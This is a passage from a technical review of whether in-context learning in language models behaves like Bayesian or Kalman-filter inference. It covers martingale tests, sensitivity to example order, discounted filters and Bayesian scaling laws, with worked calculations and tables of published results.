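where $J$ is the slope of the feedforward network's output with respect to its input and $Q$ is a learned process noise. Without $Q$, precision could keep accumulating until the model stopped responding to attention. That is a real danger here, because successive layers draw on the same tokens and the filter counts each layer's output as new evidence.

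Unlike a Kalman filter, which multiplies the gain by the innovation, this rule multiplies it by the whole attention output. If $h$ and $e$ are both 2 and the gain is 0.25, a filter with $e$ as its measurement of $h$ would leave the estimate at 2, while this rule gives 2.5. Long and colleagues describe the ordinary transformer as the special case in which every precision is 1, but with $\lambda = \lambda^{\text{obs}} = 1$ the gain is one half. It approaches the ordinary transformer's value of 1 only when the attention output is far more precise than the hidden state.

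They tested the design in three recommendation systems on six datasets, running each combination 20 times, and measured how often the correct item appeared among the top ten suggestions. Compared with the original systems, this rate changed by between −0.4% and +15.1%, with the largest gain from 9.5% to 10.9% of cases. On a dataset of sports products, the rate rose by 14.5% for the rarest fifth of items and 0.4% for the most popular fifth, as one would expect if tracking uncertainty helps most when data are scarce.

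The learned precisions complicate this explanation. In the second layer of a trained model, rare items had higher precision than popular ones (about 16 versus 10) and lower gain. If precision measured how much information the model had about an item, popular items should have had the higher precision. Precision seems to act more as a control on how much the model uses the attention output.

Long and colleagues also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, on question answering. The new design improved F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by an average of 3.9% across training sets in which up to 40% of the answer tokens were wrong, but by 8.3% on the clean training set. When the prompt contained distracting passages, the gain fell from 10.3% with five passages in total to 4.5% with twenty. These results support the design as a training method, but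 not the claim that it helps most when the data are noisiest.

### What the new designs imply about ordinary attention

If a layer that represents precision explicitly improves a model, then ordinary training at that scale did not achieve everything the layer provides. The ordinary model might still represent uncertainty but use it less efficiently. The new layer might also help only because it can reduce the effect of attention, whatever its precision represents. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could compare it with a layer that has a similarly flexible learned gate but no precision equations. If an ordinary transformer performed equally well, it might be tracking precision itself, or the task might not require it.

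Long and colleagues made a more direct comparison using a released model from Qiu and colleagues (2025), whose attention outputs pass through learned gates. As the context grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the relative precision that Long and colleagues calculated for the attention output rose by 28%, but the gate stayed statistically constant. The gates in this model could adjust the size of the update, but training did not produce the adjustment that Long and colleagues' filter predicts. The model could still be using uncertainty elsewhere.

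## Order of examples and the martingale test in language models

A Bayesian who treats the examples as independent evidence about a fixed task reaches the same final estimate whatever their order. Researchers can therefore test a released language model without looking inside it by shuffling the examples in a prompt, or letting the model extend the series itself, and checking whether its forecasts change when they shouldn't.

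### Why order should not matter

Write $\theta$ for the task. If the examples are independent given $\theta$, their joint probability is

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \theta)\, d\theta.$$

The product has the same value in every order, so the examples are exchangeable. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, every exchangeable distribution over an infinite sequence has this form for some $\theta$ and some prior. A test of exchangeability is therefore a test for this kind of Bayesian inference, and it doesn't require knowing the prior.

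The martingale property follows. Swapping the next item with a later one leaves the joint probability unchanged, so both have the same forecast given the data so far:

$$p(y_{n+1} = y \mid y_{1:n}) = p(y_{n+k} = y \mid y_{1:n}).$$

The forecast for a later item averages over all possible values of the unseen items before it. Suppose a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has seen three heads in four tosses. Its forecast for heads on the next toss is 2/3. Another head would raise the forecast to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, so the forecast for the toss after next is also 2/3. An imagined toss adds no information about the coin, so averaging over its outcomes leaves the forecast unchanged.

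### Letting the model continue the data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this property into a statistical test. In their motivating example, a company has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the other 50. If filling them in changes the forecast on average, the model has created evidence without any new data, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucination".

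The experiments used three kinds of synthetic data. The first was coin tosses with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for the outcome 1. The second was Gaussian numbers with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1. The third was a list of patient records written in words, where the probability of a disease was 0.3 without fever and 0.7 with it. For the coins and Gaussians, the prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations and described them as independent and identically distributed, which implies that their order carried no information.

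The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some of the data, GPT-4. For the coins and Gaussians, Falck and colleagues sampled 200 continuations from each model, either half as long as the data or twice as long. Their main statistic compares the two halves of each continuation. With $J$ continuations of length $m$, it is

$$T_{1,g} = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left(g(z^{(j)}_{n+i}) - g(z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2})\right),$$

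where $z^{(j)}_{n+i}$ is the $i$-th generated item in continuation $j$. Choosing $g(z) = z$ tests for a change in the mean, and $g(z) = z^2$ for a change in the average square. A further statistic tests whether an item is more strongly associated with its near neighbours than with distant ones, which would also violate the martingale property. They computed the same statistics for a Bayesian reference model with the right likelihood and a vague prior, and took its 95% interval as the passing range.

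The observed data were also shuffled before each continuation, so the results average over the order of the prompt and concern only what the model generates after it.

With 50 observed coin tosses and 25 generated ones, most models passed the martingale test, the main exception being GPT-4 at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. Models failed more often with 100 generated tosses. Falck and colleagues also had Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B generate 1,000 tosses after 100 observed ones, and the forecasts moved steadily towards 1.

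A slight bias towards one answer would explain why short continuations pass and long ones fail. Suppose a model forecasts a 1 with probability 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of 1s so far. After 50 ones in 100 tosses, its forecast is 0.55. It then generates too many 1s and counts them as data, so its average forecast rises to 0.57 after 50 generated tosses and 0.65 after 1,000. In the 50-toss continuation, the two halves differ by 0.009 on average, well within the test's margin of about 0.02. The short coin test would therefore miss a bias of this size, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is Bayesian.

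Falck and colleagues point out that long continuations can also fail the martingale test simply because a model with a small chance of error at each step will probably make an error somewhere in a long series. With a 1% chance per step, 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations contain an error. Falck and colleagues therefore gave short continuations more weight and discarded outliers.

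The models did worse on the Gaussian test than on the coin test. With a mean of −1, 100 observed numbers and 50 generated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. With a mean of 0, many of those models appeared to pass on short continuations. GPT-3.5's generated numbers had a variance of 0.711, although the prompt gave the variance as 1. No posterior with the right likelihood fits that result, because uncertainty about the mean can only raise the variance of a Bayesian's forecasts above 1. The Gaussian task is harder than the coin task because each number takes several tokens.

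On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell outside the reference intervals. These two generally did worst across all the tests, and they were the only models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. Falck and colleagues suggest this training may have made the models less Bayesian. They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses with random biases, where the best forecast is the exchangeable Bayesian one. The model came closer to passing but still failed some tests.

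### Whether uncertainty falls at the right rate

Falck and colleagues' remaining test comes closest to measuring covariance contraction in a language model. A model that is unsure about a coin's bias should generate some continuations with many heads and others with few. They gave the model flips of a fair coin, had it generate continuations half as long as the data, and calculated the share of heads in each. The interquartile range of these shares, the width of their middle half, measures the model's uncertainty.

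For a Bayesian with $n$ observed tosses, the variance of the shares is roughly

$$\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n/2} = \frac{0.75}{n},$$

so the spread halves when the data quadruple. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 the spread fell more slowly than this. With few observations, GPT-3.5 was also overconfident. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B were closer to the Bayesian rate, although individual runs of GPT-3 deviated more clearly than the median did.

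A match in the rate is weak evidence that a model represents its uncertainty. Only the $0.25/n$ term in the variance comes from uncertainty about the coin, and the rest comes from the finite length of the continuation. A model that had no such uncertainty and generated tosses at the observed share of heads would have a variance of $0.5/n$, so its spread would fall at the same rate as a Bayesian's and be only 18% smaller. The slow fall in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 is more informative, since neither a static posterior nor this simpler rule would produce it.

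### A filter for a drifting task

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their hypothesis assumes exchangeable data and a fixed $\theta$. The random-walk filter, with $A = 1$ and $Q > 0$, is also Bayesian, but its estimate should depend on the order of the readings because they aren't exchangeable.

Such a filter forecasts the same mean at every horizon because the random steps average to zero. Its forecast variance for a reading $k$ steps ahead is $P + kQ + R$. With $Q = R = 1$ and the settled posterior variance of 0.618, this is 2.618 one step ahead and 6.618 five steps ahead. The filter therefore passes the test on means, but the growing variance makes it fail the test on squares.

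The test on squares would detect much slower drift than this. With $Q = 0.01$ and 50 generated numbers, the average square in the second half would be 0.25 higher than in the first, about five times the sampling error in the Gaussian experiment. But a change in either direction fails the test, and only growing spread would be evidence of a drifting filter.

Results for the mean also need careful interpretation, because the reference intervals come from a static model. A random walk's continuations wander, so their averages are noisier. In the same Gaussian experiment, the statistic for the mean has a sampling error of about 0.02 for a static model and 0.29 for a random walk with $Q = 1$. A single value just outside the interval could come from either model. A large shift, or one in the same direction across many prompts, rules out both.

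For coin tosses, the variance test adds no information, because the probability of heads already determines the variance. A forecasting rule can also satisfy the martingale property exactly while giving recent tosses more weight. One such rule sets the new forecast to 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the latest toss was heads. If the old forecast is $p$, the average new one is $0.9p + 0.1p = p$. Starting from 0.5, heads-tails-tails leads to a forecast of 0.446 and tails-tails-heads to 0.465. A model that discounts old tosses in this way would pass every version of the coin test.

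The reported failures therefore differ in what they count against:

| Reported result | Static posterior | Random-walk filter |
|---|---|---|
| Coin forecasts move steadily towards 1 | against | against |
| Gaussian mean shifts | against | against, if the shift is large or consistent |
| Gaussian average square shifts | against | compatible, if the spread grows |
| GPT-3.5's numbers vary less than the noise | against | against |
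| Uncertainty falls too slowly in Llama-2-7B | against | compatible, since the variance has a floor |
| Answers depend on the order of the examples | against | compatible, if later examples count for more |

Other Kalman filters allow the mean to drift. With $A$ below 1, the forecasts move towards zero, which would fit the Gaussian results if the failures at −1 and 1 were drifts towards zero. Nobody seems to have fitted such a filter to these continuations. Even a good fit would not explain why the language model allows for drift when the prompt describes the data as identically distributed.

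### Shuffling real examples

Earlier work tested the effect of order in ordinary prompts. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) changed only the order of a handful of examples, and accuracy ranged from near the state of the art to random guessing. The effect appeared at every model size they tried and did not depend on a particular set of examples.

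Newer models show smaller effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5-nano, on classification, arithmetic and general knowledge. For each task they built ten sets of examples and tried ten orderings of each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 percentage points across orderings of the same set and 2.25 points across different sets. In the Qwen2.5 family, the standard deviation across orderings fell from 2.2 points in the smallest model to 1.2 in the 7-billion-weight version. But it was 2.3 points for GPT-5-nano, where order mattered more than the choice of examples.

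The comparison probably understates the importance of order. When Li and colleagues replaced the examples, they kept the permutation fixed relative to an alphabetical list, so each new set also put different examples first and last. The variation they attribute to selection therefore includes some of the effect of order.

Either result rules out an exact static posterior over independent examples. A filter that assumes drift could produce order effects because it would give the latest examples the most weight. Orderings that put the clearest examples last should therefore help any model that filters this way. Lu and colleagues found that a good ordering for one model did not transfer to another. This counts against a shared recency rule as the main cause, though models with different priors or memory lengths could still favor different orderings.

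Li and colleagues also found that the best permutation for one mathematics dataset was no better than a random one for another. This result is less informative, because the same permutation puts different examples in each position.

### What order costs in prediction

Some researchers accept these failures and argue that they matter little in practice. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose judging a model by its log loss on the next item, and by how far that loss exceeds a Bayesian's. They split the excess into two parts:

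$$\text{average over orders of } \text{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \text{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J.$$

Here $b$ is the Bayesian forecast, $q_g$ is the model's forecast when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ is the average of its forecasts over all orders. The remaining term, $J$, is the extra loss from using a single order instead of this average, and it is never negative. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.7 and the model's forecasts are 0.6 for one order and 0.8 for the other. Their average equals the Bayesian forecast, so the whole excess loss of 0.036 bits comes from using a single order.

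On sequences of 256 random 0s and 1s, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess loss of 0.020 bits per prediction and Qwen2.5-14B had 0.011. In a companion experiment that averaged forecasts over different orders, the excess losses were 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits. Most of the departure from Bayesian prediction therefore seems to cancel across orders, as stated in the paper's title.

Errors in probability can add little to log loss, though, as the example with 0.6 and 0.8 shows. The 7B model's probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. After 256 tosses of a fair coin, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of only about 3 points. The model's error is small for predicting the next toss but larger than the uncertainty that should remain about the coin, which is what the filtering proposal concerns. Users also normally supply examples in only one order, so the model doesn't give them the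 forecast averaged over orders.

Chlon and colleagues trace the order effect to positional encoding, which marks each token's position in a transformer. They changed the position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example appeared to occupy the same place, but kept the words within each example in order. The variance of the model's forecasts across example orders fell about 21-fold, from 0.0051 to 0.00024. The model also became slightly less accurate, with its loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

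They then trained small transformers on independent coin tosses. Without positional encoding, the variance across orders was zero to numerical precision, and with any of four common encodings it was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. The zero was guaranteed, because the version without encoding pooled its tokens in a way that ignores order. The variances with encoding were thousands of times smaller than the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, so a transformer with positional encoding can evidently learn to make predictions that barely depend on order when its training data are exchangeable. The encoding makes order effects possible, but their size in a language model is probably due more to training on text, where order usually matters.

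Other results in the same paper support the Bayesian account more directly. A linear probe recovered the number of 1s and the sequence length from the activations almost perfectly. Chlon and colleagues also copied the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another with a different count, which restored about 88% of the difference between the two forecasts. Copying a random part of the same size had no such effect. The network therefore relies at least partly on a summary of the data that ignores order.

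They also tested regression prompts, where the model continued a list of number pairs. With four pairs, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts on 95% of prompts were closer to the full Bayesian forecast than to a least-squares forecast that ignored uncertainty about the slope. Across the one- and two-input tasks and both model sizes, the forecast variance for each question correlated with the Bayesian variance at 0.57 to 0.83. Forecasts that were too wide by a fixed amount might produce the first result but not this correlation, so the models' uncertainty does seem to vary somewhat as a posterior covariance would require. The match was far from exact, with an excess of 0.77 bits in the four-pair case.

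The practical effect of order varies with the task and the model. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the right answer varied by 1.6 points across orderings of eight examples. Averaging its predictions over 16 orderings left accuracy at about 70%. When the prompt contained retrieved passages instead of examples, averaging over their order reduced log loss by 0.104 nats per token in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 in Llama-3.1-8B.

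### Wrong priors or wrong updates

A different reply is that the fault lies in models' priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any data. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to complete 50 variants of a sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt helped little unless the model was instruction-tuned. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever the stated bias.

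Examples improved the models' forecasts more than instructions did. As few as three coin flips in the prompt brought the forecasts noticeably closer to the true bias, though a gap remained after 100. Larger models didn't do much better, and in the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion weights, the largest model was mostly worse at using the examples than the smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models broadly update as a Bayesian would and that most deviations come from poor priors.

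This doesn't answer Falck and colleagues, because the martingale property holds for every prior. A Bayesian who begins with a strong belief in heads will make poor forecasts, but generating more tosses from those forecasts won't shift them on average. Gupta and colleagues set exchangeability aside and did not run the martingale test.

Their own results also suggest that the models' updates differ from those of a static Bayesian learner, which assumes the coin's bias is fixed. In one experiment, the first 50 flips had a 75% chance of heads and the next 50 had a 25% chance. A static Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would end with a forecast of about 0.5, and a moderately wrong prior would change that by only a few percentage points. The models followed the switch much more closely, and for each model in the fit, the best-fitting update rule discounted older flips. A static Bayesian learner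 would not do this, whatever its prior. Like the 0.9 rule above, this rule satisfies the martingale property but depends on the order of the flips.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also found errors in the size of the updates. They showed 100 coin flips to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion weights, and compared each forecast with the exact Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models told the coins apart better but often gave forecasts near 0 or 1 when the exact forecast was far from either.

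Discounting alone would not cause a systematic overshoot. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the forecasts of a model that discounts old flips would fluctuate around 0.75. A persistent overshoot would also violate the martingale property if the model continued the series, because it would generate too many heads and raise its forecast further in response.

Samanta and colleagues also gave the models the same flips in two formats, one per turn of a conversation or all in a single prompt. The forecasts differed visibly between formats in the smaller models and less in the larger ones. A filter would give the same estimate in both formats, because its estimate depends only on the readings and their order.

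### Retests on newer models

In the closest retest of the martingale property, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Because there are only a few possible answers, they could read the model's exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

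This is the reverse of the coin results, where short continuations passed and long ones failed. The difference may arise because Falck and colleagues' models began with at least 20 real observations, while Llama-3.1-8B began with only a question and an instruction to keep answering. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first few answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty. When they placed five independently sampled answers in the prompt, most of the early drift disappeared. They also fine-tuned models with a penalty on drift and report more consistent forecasts with no loss of accuracy.

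A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The model's own answers also aren't evidence about a hidden task the way coin tosses are. The study's results are therefore more informative about whether a model's beliefs are consistent than about how it learns from examples.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the name for another test, which measures whether a model's confidence moves in a predictable direction while it reasons about a question. A model that fails this test tends to reinforce its initial opinion, but the failure is not direct evidence about the effect of example order.

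None of these studies repeats the original experiment on the leading models of 2026. The newest models in the order tests are from 2025, and Li and colleagues measured only their accuracy. Accuracy can show that order matters, but testing whether a drifting filter could explain the effect requires the models' probabilities.

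## How language models weigh old evidence as the prompt grows

In the coin experiment of Gupta and colleagues, the update rule that best fitted the models gave older flips less weight. Such a rule is called a discounted filter. One question is whether language models always discount older evidence or do so in response to changing data. Another is whether discounting also limits what a model can learn from a long prompt when the task stays the same.

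### The discounted filter

Before each new observation, a discounted filter raises its old posterior to a power $\gamma$, the discount factor, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$p'(x) \propto p(x \mid y_{1:k-1})^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed task. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the old posterior flattens and only the latest observation affects the estimate.

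Raising a Gaussian posterior with mean $m$ and variance $P$ to the power $\gamma$ leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the precision by $\gamma$, so the variance rises to $P/\gamma$. The predict step of a random-walk filter produces the same increase if its process noise is $Q = P(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, because then $P + Q = P/\gamma$. Discounting is therefore equivalent to assuming that the task drifts, with a drift variance proportional to the current variance. The fading-memory filters that Ollivier describes use the same operation.

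With $H = 1$, the precision after each reading is

$$P_k^{-1} = \gamma\,P_{k-1}^{-1} + R^{-1},$$

which settles when $P = R(1-\gamma)$. The gain settles at $1 - \gamma$, so each new estimate is $\gamma$ times the old one plus $1-\gamma$ times the latest reading. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the variance stops at $0.05R$, the level that a static filter with a broad prior reaches after 20 readings. In that sense the filter remembers about 20 items. There is no sharp cut-off, though, and a reading 20 steps old still has 36% of the weight of the newest.

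If the task is fixed, forgetting makes the estimate less accurate. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the estimate's average squared error never falls below $R(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, or about $0.026R$, however long the prompt. A static filter reaches that error after 39 readings and keeps improving.

### A die and a Gaussian that change halfway

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, fitted this filter to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model received 100 observations whose source changed at item 51. In one task, the favoured face of a loaded die changed. In the other, the mean of readings with noise variance 1 jumped from 2 to −2. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities for each observation before revealing it, then chose the $\gamma$ that minimised the total KL divergence between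 the model's forecasts and the filter's.

The best-fitting $\gamma$ was below 1 for every model, and instruction-tuned versions discounted older evidence more strongly than base versions. Each model family also had a characteristic discount rate across the two tasks.

The Gaussian task shows how forgetting old readings helps a filter. The table gives the estimated mean after the change, assuming a broad prior and readings of exactly 2 or −2.

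| Readings since the change | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.32 | −0.61 |
| 25 | 0.67 | −0.95 | −1.71 |
| 50 | 0.00 | −1.71 | −1.98 |

After all 100 readings, the static filter's estimate of the mean is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the current mean is 20 standard deviations from the estimate. The estimate from the filter with $\gamma = 0.9$ is off by 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Any model that adjusts to the change at all will look more like the second filter than the first.

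Zhang and colleagues also report that the distance between a model and its fitted filter was typically less than 13% of the total error, and conclude that the models are proficient at discounted updating. The rest of the total is the distance between the filter and the truth, which is bound to be large just after a change. For the Gaussian task with $\gamma = 0.9$, the filter's slow reaction to the jump contributes about 42 nats, or 0.42 per item over the whole series. A model's mean forecast could differ from the filter's by 0.32 at every item, which is as large as the filter's own uncertainty, and still be within the 13% figure, because the difference would add only 0.05 nats per item, about a tenth of the total.

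The paper makes conflicting claims about attention. Its introduction describes the quality of inference as "decoupled" from the size of attention scores, but its results section presents attention as a primary influence on that quality. For Llama-3.1-8B on the die task, it reports a correlation of −0.85 between the final layer's attention to past evidence and the distance from the fitted filter. Gupta and colleagues had found correlations of 0.02 and −0.03 in a similar test with coins. The −0.85 correlation may come from position in the prompt. Early on, there is little past evidence to attend to and the forecasts are probably poor, so attention could rise and errors fall as the prompt grows without one causing the other. Comparing prompts of equal length would remove this trend.

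### Whether the forgetting is built in

Zhang and colleagues describe the discounting as intrinsic to the models. However, both of their tasks include a change in the data, which makes it useful to discount older evidence. A learner with no fixed discount could produce the same result if it expected occasional changes.

Suppose a learner assigns each item a 1% chance of bringing a new mean, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 9. It weights the first 50 readings, all around 2, equally. A single reading of −2 then raises its probability of a change from 1% to 87%, and from then on it gives little weight to the old readings. By a rough calculation, a discounted filter fitted to this learner's forecasts on the Gaussian task would have a $\gamma$ of about 0.7. On a series without a change, the fitted $\gamma$ would be close to 1.

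A stationary control would distinguish between the two. It would use the same models, prompts and fitting procedure, with 100 observations from a source that never changes. Zhang and colleagues report no such control. They do show that the model's final-layer activations fall into two clusters, which match the periods before and after the change almost perfectly. A sudden switch explains this split at least as well as gradual forgetting does, since a filter with $\gamma = 0.9$ needs seven readings before its estimate changes sign.

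Gupta and colleagues also fitted their discounts to a series that changed halfway. The last column of the table converts each discount $\gamma$ into the filter's effective memory, $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips.

| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Flips remembered |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
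| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Instruction tuning shortened the memory of Gemma and Llama but lengthened that of Mistral, so the pattern Zhang and colleagues report is not universal. Several of the values are also implausibly low to describe how the models behave in general, because a model with a memory of only two flips could not learn much from a prompt of 100.

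The closest thing to a stationary control comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, who measured how many new coin flips an old record is worth. They gave a model a record of $n$ flips, followed by $m$ new flips of the same coin, and varied the share of heads in each part. If the final forecast moves by $a$ per unit change in the old share and by $s$ per unit change in the new share, the record is worth

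$$w = m\,\frac{a}{s}$$

flips. For a static Bayesian learner, $w$ equals $n$. For a discounted filter with Gupta and colleagues' update rule, it is approximately

$$w = m\,\frac{\gamma^m\,(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted $\gamma$ of 0.47 implies that after sixteen new flips, a record of 64 should count for only about 0.0001 flips. Li and colleagues found that it counted for 17, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.96. The studies used different prompts, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a single built-in rate of forgetting. The record still counted for far less than 64 flips, and its weight hardly grew once the record was longer than 32 flips, much as a filter with $\gamma = 0.96$ would predict. This isn't a perfect control either, because the new flips often had a different share of heads from the record, which might itself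 suggest a change.

Two further results from the same study are evidence against a discounted filter, whatever its discount rate. The first is that the layout of the text affected the forecasts more than the age of the evidence did. Li and colleagues put the sixteen new flips on the same line as the record instead of starting a new line. With $\gamma = 0.96$, those flips should have about half the total weight because they are the most recent. Llama-3.1-8B's forecast did not respond to them, and the forecasts of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B responded only weakly.

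In the second, they replaced the record with a summary that stated the number of heads and tails, so there was no oldest flip to forget. They then asked each model for the probability of heads on the next toss. For Llama-3.1-8B, a summary of 64 flips counted as much as 22 flips, and the full record as much as 21. For Qwen3-8B, the summary counted as much as 13 flips and the full record as much as 32. A model can evidently give old evidence too little weight without forgetting the oldest part of it.

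Samanta and colleagues used coins with a constant bias, and their smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to one half. Heavy discounting by the power rule would produce this error. Raising the posterior for a coin to a power $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks the counts of heads and tails but leaves a uniform prior unchanged, so the prior keeps pulling the forecast toward one half. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the average forecast settles at 0.73 with $\gamma = 0.95$ but at 0.58 with $\gamma = 0.5$. A weak response to all the evidence, old and new, would produce much the same forecasts. Neither explains why the larger models' forecasts overshot.

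*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that forgetting is built into attention. In its analysis, attention combines earlier tasks using fixed weights that decline with distance. In its experiments, performance fell most on the tasks that came early in a prompt once later tasks followed. Such weights would also apply when nothing in the prompt changes, so the theory predicts that the model would discount old evidence even in a stationary control. Unlike a filter, which keeps only its discounted posterior, the model still has the old tokens in its context, so it could recover their contents through another part of the network or in response to a different question.

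The spread of a model's forecasts after a change also hints at how it weighs old evidence. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model received a series of 1,000 numbers centred on 300, followed by numbers centred on 700. The mean of its forecasts moved quickly to the new level, while their variance jumped and took longer to settle. A discounted Kalman filter with a known noise level can't produce such a jump, because its variance doesn't depend on the readings, but a learner that infers from the readings that the level may have changed would produce one.

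A discounted filter that also estimates the noise would become less certain too, because for a while the data it retains include both groups. A single rate of forgetting can also explain why the variance settles more slowly than the mean. When the old numbers still have a tenth of the weight, the mean has moved 90% of the way from the old group's mean to the new one's, but the extra variance from mixing the groups is still at 36% of its peak.

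### Three shapes for a learning curve

If the task stays the same, the accounts predict that uncertainty falls at different rates as examples accumulate. The table shows the posterior variance for a noise variance of 1 and a broad prior. The last column assumes that every example after the first removes 10% of the remaining variance.

| Examples | Static posterior | Discounted, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Exponential fall |
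|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.387 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.050 | about $10^{-46}$ |

The variance of a static posterior falls as $1/n$, while the variance of a discounted one levels off at a floor. The strong contraction claim in Kiruluta's second theorem implies exponential decay, shown in the exponential column. The first two curves are hard to tell apart in prompts with few examples, since they differ by only 25% at ten examples. An exponential curve would not be enough to support the theorem, because a static learner choosing from a short list of tasks would also produce one.

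A language model's loss may also level off because the remaining error is noise in the data, or because the model has reached a limit of its own. Attributing the plateau to forgetting therefore requires knowing how well an ideal learner would have done.

### Curves fitted to language models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve for a learner with a finite list of tasks. In its simplest form, the expected probability of the right answer after $n$ examples is

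$$p_n = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}.$$

$P^+$ is the probability that the correct task assigns to each example, $P^-$ is the probability under the alternatives, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors. The coefficient $K$ adjusts how much evidence an example supplies. With $P^+ = 0.9$, $P^- = 0.3$, a prior of 1% for the correct task and $K = 1$, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.31 with no examples to 0.57 after four and 0.89 after eight. The curve stays low while the prior dominates, then rises quickly and levels off at 0.9. Evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, $n$, so earlier examples keep their full weight as the prompt grows.

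Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian law with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve, first on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues. When they fitted the whole curve, the Bayesian law's error relative to the average probability was 0.028, slightly worse than the 0.027 of the other three. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error of the four, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

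The four laws had nearly equal average errors on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights: 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law, 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law. Most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that Bayesian learning is compatible with the curves, but they don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit just as well. They also left out the last 10% of each context window, where many models got worse, so their fits are weak evidence about the longest prompts.

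Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. They gave models up to 128 question-and-answer examples of a persona, such as a narcissistic one, and measured the probability that the next answer would match it. They also steered the models by adding a vector associated with the persona to the internal activations. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

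$$\log o = a\,\mu + b + g\,N^{1-\alpha},$$

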